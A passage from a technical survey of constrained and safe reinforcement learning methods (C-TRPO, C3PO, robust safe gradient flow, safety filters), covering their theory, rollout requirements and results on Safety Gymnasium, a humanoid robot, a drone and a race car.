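When estimation errors or an unsafe start put the policy over the cost limit, the barrier is undefined. C-TRPO then takes TRPO steps that reduce cost and ignore reward, as CPO does. It resumes reward steps only after the cost falls to a threshold below the limit, a method called hysteresis, because resuming them right below the limit could make training switch back and forth. The paper sets this threshold at 80 per cent of the limit, so with a limit of 25, recovery continues until the estimated cost is at most 20.

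Hysteresis also adds a safety margin that isn't part of the theory. If the policy is close to the limit and the cost estimates are noisy, some estimates will exceed the limit and start a recovery, which pushes the policy well inside the limit. Some of C-TRPO's safety could therefore come from hysteresis rather than from the barrier.

Milosevic and colleagues tested this by running C-TRPO and CPO with and without hysteresis. Hysteresis made both methods safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had a lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier also improves safety.

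Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to recovery steps that ignore reward. In their example, a robot can move from its first state to a second one, where one action is safe and earns a reward and another incurs a cost. The best policy moves to the second state and takes the safe action. If the initial policy sometimes chooses the costly action, the quickest way to reduce cost is to avoid the second state. Under a zero cost limit, CPO's recovery steps therefore never make the robot more likely to go there. If the initial policy moves to the second state with probability 0.1, the return never exceeds a tenth of the optimum.

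They prove this for CPO, but C-TRPO has the same kind of recovery step. C-TRPO also cannot handle a limit of zero when costs are never negative, because no policy then has a positive margin and the barrier is undefined, so it cannot guide training. Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit is the wrong specification when any violation is catastrophic, such as a robot colliding with a person. Their method always pursues some fraction of the possible cost reduction and uses the rest of the trust region for reward. However, they assume training takes place where violations do no harm.

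### Results on Safety Gymnasium

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems. Four are locomotion tasks, in which the robot earns reward for distance and incurs cost for moving too fast. The other four are navigation tasks, in which it earns reward for reaching goals or similar achievements and incurs cost in unsafe states. They trained each method five times on each task, for 10 million time steps, and used $\beta = 1$ for C-TRPO throughout.

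The table compares C-TRPO with CPO and P3O. P3O is a version of PPO whose objective subtracts a fixed multiple of any predicted cost above the limit. Each cell gives the final reward, the final cost and the cost regret. The cost limit is 25.

| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 / 18.8 / 244 | 3,107 / 25.1 / 1,324 | 3,123 / 21.2 / 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 / 20.0 / 105 | 2,824 / 23.1 / 1,142 | 3,020 / 27.0 / 228 |
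| Humanoid | 5,513 / 12.2 / 186 | 5,570 / 16.2 / 117 | 5,492 / 4.2 / 0 |
| Hopper | 1,669 / 20.4 / 1,056 | 1,696 / 25.7 / 3,568 | 1,634 / 14.6 / 14 |
| CarButton | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6,300 | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6,067 | 0.2 / 40.9 / 12,134 |
| PointGoal | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2,460 | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2,532 | 5.7 / 17.1 / 1,215 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1,466 | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2,247 | 0.9 / 13.1 / 1,368 |
| PointPush | 0.9 / 27.1 / 2,626 | 0.7 / 28.9 / 2,701 | 0.7 / 14.1 / 832 |

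C-TRPO achieved about as much reward as CPO, with lower cost regret in six of the eight tasks. The reduction was large in Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, but only about 3 per cent in PointGoal and PointPush, well within the variation between runs. So the barrier seems to help most in the locomotion tasks.

P3O had lower cost regret than C-TRPO in six tasks. In the navigation tasks it also earned less reward, and in RacecarCircle it earned almost none. Milosevic and colleagues attribute P3O's low regret to the wide margin it keeps from the cost limit, which they say reduces its reward. This explanation doesn't fit the locomotion tasks, where P3O earned about as much reward as C-TRPO or more. In Ant, P3O's cost regret was 11, compared with 244 for C-TRPO, at nearly equal reward. Someone training a physical robot to walk, without a simulator, would have had good reason to choose P3O.

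Milosevic and colleagues classify C-TRPO as probably safe at the end of training, based on an average over all tasks. However, its final cost was above the limit in three of the four navigation tasks. Its cost regret was positive in every task, whereas the exact method would have no cost regret if it started from a safe policy.

Two smaller tests in the Ant task concern robustness. Adding noise to the cost estimates increased the cost regret and slightly reduced the final reward. Raising $\beta$ made training more cautious and reduced the return only above $\beta = 1$. Milosevic and colleagues attribute this reduction partly to noise in the barrier term, which a larger $\beta$ amplifies.

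*CSPO* includes an independent test of C-TRPO on nine tasks, with the same limit and five runs per task. C-TRPO ended below the limit in all five locomotion tasks and in PointGoal, where its cost was 24.8. It ended above the limit in the other three navigation tasks: CarButton (34.8), CarGoal (28.3) and PointButton (28.9).

### C3PO: a simpler loss and a weaker aim

C-TRPO inherits TRPO's computationally demanding updates and needs a separate recovery phase. Central path proximal policy optimisation (C3PO) replaces both with an extra term in PPO's loss. The 2025 paper also distinguishes two goals that researchers often confuse. *Safe exploration* requires every policy during training to satisfy the limit, while *safe convergence* requires this only of the final policy. Safe convergence can be enough when training takes place in a simulator. C3PO aims for safe convergence and allows unsafe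 policies during training.

The derivation starts from the logarithmic barrier, whose surrogate depends only on the fraction $f = A/m$ of the margin that an update would use:

$$\Psi = -f - \log(1-f).$$

For a positive $f$, this grows with $f$. Limiting the barrier divergence is therefore the same as limiting $f$ to some fraction $w$, and the logarithm is no longer needed. C3PO enforces the simpler limit with a penalty, so that its loss is

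$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \kappa\,\max\big\{0,\ \hat A_C(\theta) - \min(m,\, wm)\big\},$$

with $\hat A_C$ a clipped estimate of the change in expected cost. The experiments used $w = 0.05$, so the penalty starts once an update would use more than a twentieth of the remaining margin. This corresponds to a barrier divergence of about 0.0013.

In the two-action example, the penalty stops the first update from $p = 0.5$ at 0.505 if $\kappa > 1$. After about 14 updates, half the margin is left. The policy approaches 0.6 without crossing it, and the penalty does not change the final optimum because it recedes as the margin shrinks. In general, the penalty gives the same solution as the constraint if the problem is convex and $\kappa$ exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. With a neural network the problem is not convex, and nobody knows the multiplier in advance. The experiments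 used a penalty weight of 30.

If the policy is over the limit, $m$ is negative and $\min(m, wm)$ is $m$. The penalty then applies until the predicted cost has fallen by the whole excess. In this case C3PO's loss is the same as P3O's, as it also is whenever $w = 1$. The reward term stays active during this correction, so C3PO avoids the reward-free recovery steps that Wagner and colleagues criticise. However, C3PO replaces the infinite barrier with a finite penalty, which a large enough gain in estimated reward can outweigh, and PPO's clipping only loosely limits the size of an update.

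Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on the same eight tasks, again with a cost limit of 25, five runs and 10 million steps. Its final cost was below the limit in six tasks, often by a wide margin. In Humanoid, it was 1.2. Among the methods that met the limit, C3PO earned the highest reward in Hopper and PointPush. In PointPush it earned 4.5, and no other method earned more than 1.1. In HalfCheetah it earned 2,458, less than C-TRPO's 2,841.

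C3PO exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin in two tasks. It ended with a cost of 53.4 in CarButton, more than twice the limit, and 37.9 in PointGoal, while C-TRPO ended at 34.0 and 23.3. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 378 in CarButton, so C3PO eliminated most of the cost there but did not achieve safe convergence.

The paper proposes that staying safe from early in training can improve the final reward, because a network that reaches the limit too soon may settle at a poor local optimum there. PointPush fits this explanation, but HalfCheetah is evidence against it, and the researchers hand-picked the training curves they present in support.

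The evidence for safety during training is also limited. The introduction describes C3PO as strictly feasible during training, but the results section claims feasibility only for most iterations. The results table lists final costs but not cost regret, so it cannot show how often or by how much C3PO exceeded the cost limit before the end of training.

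## High-probability guarantees and tests on real robots, 2025–2026

A family of methods from 2025 and 2026 guarantees, with a stated probability, that no policy during training exceeds the cost limit by more than a stated amount, even when the algorithm has to estimate expected cost from trials. C-TRPO and C3PO offer no informative guarantee in that case. The stated amount depends on the number of trials per update and on any systematic error in the estimates. For a neural network, the guarantee requires far more trials than anyone can run, and the experiments that led to tests on real robots used fewer.

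### A safety inequality for every update

The idea comes from control engineering, where a control barrier function is used to keep a machine in a safe region. The function is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and the controller lets it fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value. The machine therefore has to slow down as it nears the edge and never crosses it.

*Control Barrier Function Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (2022) applies this rule to an optimisation algorithm. The parameter vector replaces the machine's position, and the margin left under the constraint is the barrier function. The resulting safe gradient flow stays in the safe set in continuous time, like the flow under a barrier potential. It approaches the projected gradient flow as one design parameter grows.

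Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned the flow into a policy-gradient method with finite steps. "Anytime" means that the user can stop training at any update and have a safe policy. The safe set here contains the policy parameters whose expected cost is within the limit $b$. Let $g$ be the gradient of expected return, $a$ the gradient of expected cost and $m = b - J_C(\theta)$ the margin. The later version, the robust safe gradient flow (RSGF), solves

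$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\|\xi - g\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le \eta\, m,$$

and moves the parameters by $\alpha\xi$. The user chooses the positive numbers $\eta$ and $\beta$. The update therefore follows the direction closest to the reward gradient among those that satisfy a safety inequality.

To see why this keeps the policy safe, suppose the gradient of expected cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

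$$J_C(\theta+\alpha\xi) \le J_C(\theta) + \alpha\, a^\top\xi + \tfrac{L\alpha^2}{2}\|\xi\|^2.$$

The safety inequality limits the middle term to $\alpha\eta m - \tfrac{\alpha\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2$. If $\alpha \le \beta/L$, the negative part at least cancels the last term, and the new margin is at least $(1-\alpha\eta)\,m$, so each update uses at most a fraction $\alpha\eta$ of the margin. C3PO has a similar rule but enforces it only with a penalty.

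In the two-action example, reward and cost are both $p$ and the limit is 0.6. At $p = 0.5$ with $\eta = \beta = 1$, the inequality is $\xi + \xi^2/2 \le 0.1$, so $\xi = 0.095$. A step size of 0.5 moves $p$ to 0.548 and reduces the margin from 0.1 to 0.052.

Completing the square shows that the permitted directions form a ball centred at $-a/\beta$. If the policy is on the limit, the ball's surface passes through zero, and every nonzero permitted direction lowers the cost. If the policy is over the limit, the ball excludes zero, so the update has to reduce the cost. Far over the limit, the ball can be empty, and the algorithm then moves along $-a/\beta$ without considering reward.

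The solution has the form

$$\xi = \frac{g - \nu a}{1+\beta\nu},$$

with $\nu$ a price on cost. Mestres and colleagues point out the similarity to primal-dual methods. But RSGF computes the price afresh at every update, as CPO does, and also shortens the step when the price is high.

### The same update in the Fisher metric

RSGF measures both lengths in the Euclidean norm, so its steps depend on the units of the parameters. Using the Fisher matrix $F$ for both lengths, and the natural gradient $F^{-1}g$ as the preferred direction, gives

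$$\xi = \frac{F^{-1}(g - \nu a)}{1+\beta\nu}.$$

This is a natural gradient step on return minus $\nu$ times cost, the same direction as in CPO and C-TRPO except for the value of $\nu$. The safety argument still holds, but $L$ now has to bound the curvature of the cost relative to $F$. If the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ is $\lambda$, a step size up to $\beta\lambda/L$ is certainly small enough, but $\lambda$ can be close to zero.

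Changing only the preferred direction to the natural gradient would bring back the mismatch that Thomas and colleagues found in 2013. In their triangle example, the natural gradient at the constrained optimum is $(0.081, 8.119)$ and the cost gradient for the sloping edge is $(1,1)$. With $\beta = 1$, the Euclidean version of the safety problem turns the natural gradient into the direction $(-0.83, 0.40)$. The search then moves away from the optimum towards the corner, even though every step respects the limit. If the safety problem also uses the Fisher metric, the search stays at the optimum.

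The version used on the robots has a mismatch of this kind. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the preferred direction is the full weight update PPO would make using Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately. The algorithm then corrects this update in the Euclidean norm. The researchers treat the update's difference from the true gradient as bias, which does not weaken the safety inequality but could lead training to a worse policy on the limit.

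### What estimates can guarantee

An algorithm that learns from trials has to estimate $g$, $a$ and $m$. The two 2025 papers assume that these estimates are correct on average. The second, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), also gives a number of trials sufficient to recover from an unsafe policy with a chosen probability. The 2026 paper extends the theory to biased estimates, which PPO and most actor-critic methods use.

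Its Proposition 2 concerns the excess $v_k = J_C(\theta_k) - b$, which is negative for a safe policy. Let $\zeta$ bound the bias of the cost estimate and $\tilde\zeta$ the bias of each of the $n$ coordinates of the cost gradient, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance for sampling error. With a constant step size and $N$ rollouts (recorded trials) per update, the following holds for all of the first $K$ updates together, with probability at least $1-K\delta$:

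$$v_k \le (1-\alpha\eta)^k\, v_0 + \big[1-(1-\alpha\eta)^k\big]\,\bar c, \qquad \bar c = \zeta + \varepsilon + \frac{(\sqrt n\,\tilde\zeta + \varepsilon)^2}{2\eta(\beta - L\alpha)}.$$

Training that starts with a safe policy never exceeds the limit by more than $\bar c$. If it starts with an unsafe one, the excess shrinks towards $\bar c$ at a constant rate. Both results hold if $\alpha$ is below both $1/\eta$ and $\beta/L$, the estimated ball of permitted directions is never empty, and $N$ is large enough.

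The quadratic term in the safety inequality, which CPO's linear constraint lacks, makes this possible. If the gradient estimate is off by a vector $e$, the predicted change in cost is off by at most $\alpha\|e\|\|\xi\|$. The quadratic term subtracts a multiple of $\|\xi\|^2$, so the remaining error is at most proportional to $\|e\|^2$, however long the step is.

More rollouts reduce $\varepsilon$ but not the bias. In a network with 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.001 per coordinate adds up to a gradient error of 0.32, which contributes 0.1 to $\bar c$ if the denominator is 1. An engineer who knew $\bar c$ could lower the cost limit by $\bar c$ and satisfy the original limit with high probability, but the paper has no tight value for these biases in PPO-style estimates.

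RSGF also handles noise near the limit better than CPO. In the two-action example with 100 trials per update, the estimated cost is typically off by 0.05, and CPO carries that full error into the next policy. With $\alpha\eta = 0.1$, RSGF averages the errors over roughly ten updates, so its policies typically miss the limit by only about 0.011. Nearly half the policies would still exceed the limit unless the engineer lowers it.

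### How many rollouts the bound requires

Let $B$ be the largest absolute cost a single rollout can record, and $\tilde B$ the largest absolute value of any coordinate of its gradient estimate. Proposition 2 requires

$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{2B^2\log(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{2n\tilde B^2\log(4n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

The first number covers the cost estimate and the second its gradient. For $B = \tilde B = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.05, the requirements are:

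| Quantity to estimate | Rollouts per update, $\delta = 0.001$ | Rollouts per update, $\delta = 0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 6,600 | 10,300 |
| Cost gradient, 2 parameters | 14,400 | 21,700 |
| Cost gradient, 100,000 parameters | 1.6 billion | 2.0 billion |

The failure probabilities of the updates add up, so $\delta = 0.001$ per update guarantees nothing over 1,000 updates. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.00001 limits the total to 0.01 and needs only moderately more rollouts, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. The main obstacle is the number of parameters.

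Part of the 1.6 billion comes from using one tolerance for both estimates. The gradient error is squared in $\bar c$, so if the denominator is 1, an error of 0.22 would contribute only 0.05. Allowing that error would still require 79 million rollouts per update, which is impossible on a robot and impractical in most simulators.

The Fisher metric would not remove this dependence on $n$. Suppose the algorithm estimates the gradient by multiplying each rollout's cost by the gradient of its log-probability, and let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for whole rollouts. The natural measure of the error is $e^\top F^{-1}e$, whose average is at most

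$$\frac{B^2}{N}\,\mathrm{trace}(F^{-1}F) = \frac{nB^2}{N}.$$

Even a typical error of 0.05 would then require up to 40 million rollouts for 100,000 parameters. Like CPO's bound, these are worst-case calculations, and a real gradient estimate may be much less noisy.

### A humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports tests on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie. The researchers trained neural-network policies in simulation and ran them on the robots without further training. To prepare the policies for differences between simulation and hardware, they varied friction, disturbances, delays and sensor errors in the simulator.

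The humanoid learned three tasks in ten-second episodes:

- **Walking.** The body had to stay at least 0.67 m high, with roll within 0.35 radians and pitch within 0.5, and the centre of pressure had to stay within the area bounded by the feet.
- **Squatting.** The robot imitated a recorded human motion and had to keep its body at least 0.4 m high.
- **Crawling.** The body and head had to stay below 0.2 m. Training began with a limit of 0.3 m and tightened it gradually.

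In simulated walking, RSGF had violations in substantially fewer episodes than plain PPO and reached about the same final reward. In squatting and crawling, it learned the motions while staying within the height limits, which plain PPO violated. Each comparison used five training runs.

In further comparisons on the squatting task, RSGF was safer and earned more reward than CPO. It was also safer than PPO with a learned penalty weight and earned very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty weight did about as well as RSGF when the weight was right, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks. CPO's weaker results may partly reflect its settings, since it could change the policy by a divergence of at most 0.01 per update, while RSGF's check allowed 0.08 whenever the safety inequality was active.

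The drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds and keep 0.1 m away from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. PPO, trained with penalties for unsafe positions, earned somewhat more reward than RSGF but was less safe. Raising the penalties made its training unstable. RSGF kept the violation rate low throughout training. On the physical drone, its policy avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

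The researchers list several ways their experiments depart from the theory. They did not meet the bound on rollouts or the condition on the step size, and they do not know the precise biases of their estimates. The analysis does not cover the changing height limit for crawling. They also limited a smoothed, discounted sum of unsafe steps rather than the probability of a violation, because constraining that probability directly tended to stall learning.

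That substitution considerably weakens the guarantee. With $\delta = 0.1$, 500 steps per episode and a discount factor of 0.99, the paper's theorem gives an upper bound of 3.0 on the probability of a violation instead of 0.1, and a bound above 1 rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

The settings show how far practice was from the bound. For squatting and crawling, each update used 24 time steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, about as much data as 200 full episodes. The policy network had more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. For all three humanoid tasks $\alpha\eta$ was 0.00001, so over the roughly 6,000 updates of the squatting run the theorem guarantees a reduction of only 6 per cent in an initial excess. The theorem does not explain why the algorithm evidently did much better than that.

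Training took place in simulation, as it had for the uBot-5 in 2013, so the experiments test safety during training separately from the safety of the finished policy. The violations during training harmed nobody, but their rates show how the method might behave if it learned on hardware. The real robots ran only finished policies, and Proposition 2 does not cover the step from simulator to robot. The hardware tests are good evidence that a finished policy can transfer, but much weaker evidence about how often it fails, since the paper gives no failure rate for the hardware.

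### Learning on hardware with a conservative policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues trained on a real machine, using the method in which a known conservative policy takes over before the expected cost can exceed its limit. They guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in all training episodes together.

The guarantee depends on how well the algorithm estimates where its model of the machine is unreliable. The algorithm learns the dynamics from recorded trials and adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost of the conservative policy. The theorem requires this penalty to have a large weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, six state variables, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, the weight is about 340 times the model's confidence factor divided by the noise level. Even slight model uncertainty can therefore trigger the switch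 early in training.

The new policy trains in the learned model, where a simulated episode ends whenever the conservative policy would have taken over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the conservative policy would still collect, so the new policy learns to avoid the switch when it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states improves the model, which gradually allows the algorithm to try more behaviour. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best safe policy goes to zero.

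The proofs assume Gaussian noise, dynamics with known bounds on how fast they change, and a conservative policy that is safe on the real machine. They also assume a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, the same kind of quantity that makes SafeOpt's guarantee hard to verify. The experiments replaced the theoretical model with an ensemble of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty.

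In five simulated tasks where the initial model didn't match the true dynamics, the method met the cost limit throughout training and performed at least as well as the other methods that did so. It also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five training runs, the reward rose to roughly double that of the conservative policy, and the measured costs stayed within the limit. This is more direct evidence of safety during training than the humanoid and drone tests, but it comes from one task, and the method needs a safe policy to start from.

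### A barrier for learning from human judgements

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a setting where the algorithm never observes rewards or costs. Instead, people compare two results and say which is more helpful or less harmful, or judge whether a single result is acceptable. The algorithm estimates gradients by slightly perturbing the policy and asking for comparisons. It also runs the perturbed policies, so they must be safe too.

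The method maximises return plus a logarithmic barrier for each safety constraint. It estimates each constraint's margin from the acceptability judgements and uses a pessimistic value, which strengthens the barrier. It sets the step size so that no margin shrinks by more than half in one update. To reduce noise, it runs the original and perturbed policies with the same random numbers, so their results differ only after the policies choose different actions.

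The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-T\delta$, every policy and every perturbed policy satisfies all the constraints over $T$ updates. It assumes a safe starting policy with a known margin, known smoothness constants and a known relation between the quality of a result and people's answers. It also assumes that, near the limits, some direction increases all the small margins at once.

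These conditions guarantee a positive margin, but it can be tiny. For three constraints, the guaranteed margin is only about 0.00001 times the barrier weight, even with the most favourable constants in the proof. The number of judgements needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return grows as $\varepsilon^{-8} + n^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and only $n = 8$ parameters, this is about 300 billion before constant factors. The barrier is part of the objective, so it also moves the optimum, as in IPO. The steps use ordinary gradients, so the Fisher matrix appears only in the convergence proof.

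The experiments used simulated judges. In a problem with six states and three constraints, no policy violated a constraint in ten runs of 2,000 updates, and the smallest margin was 0.048. A primal-dual method violated a constraint at about two thirds of its updates but earned more reward.

A second test adjusted eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters. Over three runs, the smallest estimated margin was 0.025, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its updates exceeded the limit. Each run used more than 100 million simulated judgements, more than people could have supplied.

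### Safety filters for single actions

Limits on policies work with averages, whereas a safety filter checks each command just before the machine carries it out. Suppose a robot is a distance $h$ from a wall and its policy commands a speed $u$ towards it. A filter based on a control barrier function requires

$$\dot h \ge -\eta h, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad u \le \eta h,$$

and replaces any faster command with the fastest permitted one. With $\eta = 2$ per second, the robot may approach at 1 m/s from half a metre away but only at 0.2 m/s from a tenth of a metre. RSGF applies the same inequality to the cost margin of a policy, once per update. The filter applies it to the distance from the wall, many times per second.

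The filter can therefore protect the robot near the wall in every episode, whereas a limit on expected cost permits an occasional collision. It also catches dangerous commands caused by exploration noise, and it works regardless of how well trained the network is or how many weights it has.

The filter requires a model of how commands affect the robot's motion and a barrier function that leaves at least one permitted command in every safe state. Distance to an obstacle is enough as a barrier function only if the robot can stop instantly. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs one metre to stop, so its barrier function has to subtract that braking distance. Such a function is much harder to find for a walking humanoid with changing foot contacts, and sensor errors can make even a correct one fail.

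*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a filter does not solve the constrained learning problem either. The filter can keep the robot away from the wall without teaching the policy a good route around it. The method of Wendl and colleagues both screens each action by predicted cost and trains the policy to need fewer interventions.

Natural gradients can also guide exploration at the level of single actions. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) shift the mean of a Gaussian policy in each state towards actions with higher estimated return. If the policy's covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, the Fisher matrix for its mean is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so their shift, $\Sigma$ times the gradient of estimated return, is a natural gradient step. Where the estimated cost is over the limit, they use the matching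 metric to project this step onto directions that reduce cost without reducing return, which makes it a projected natural gradient step. Unlike a filter with a known model, the method relies on learned cost estimates, and Li and colleagues warn that it does not control cost effectively when those estimates are poor, especially early in training.
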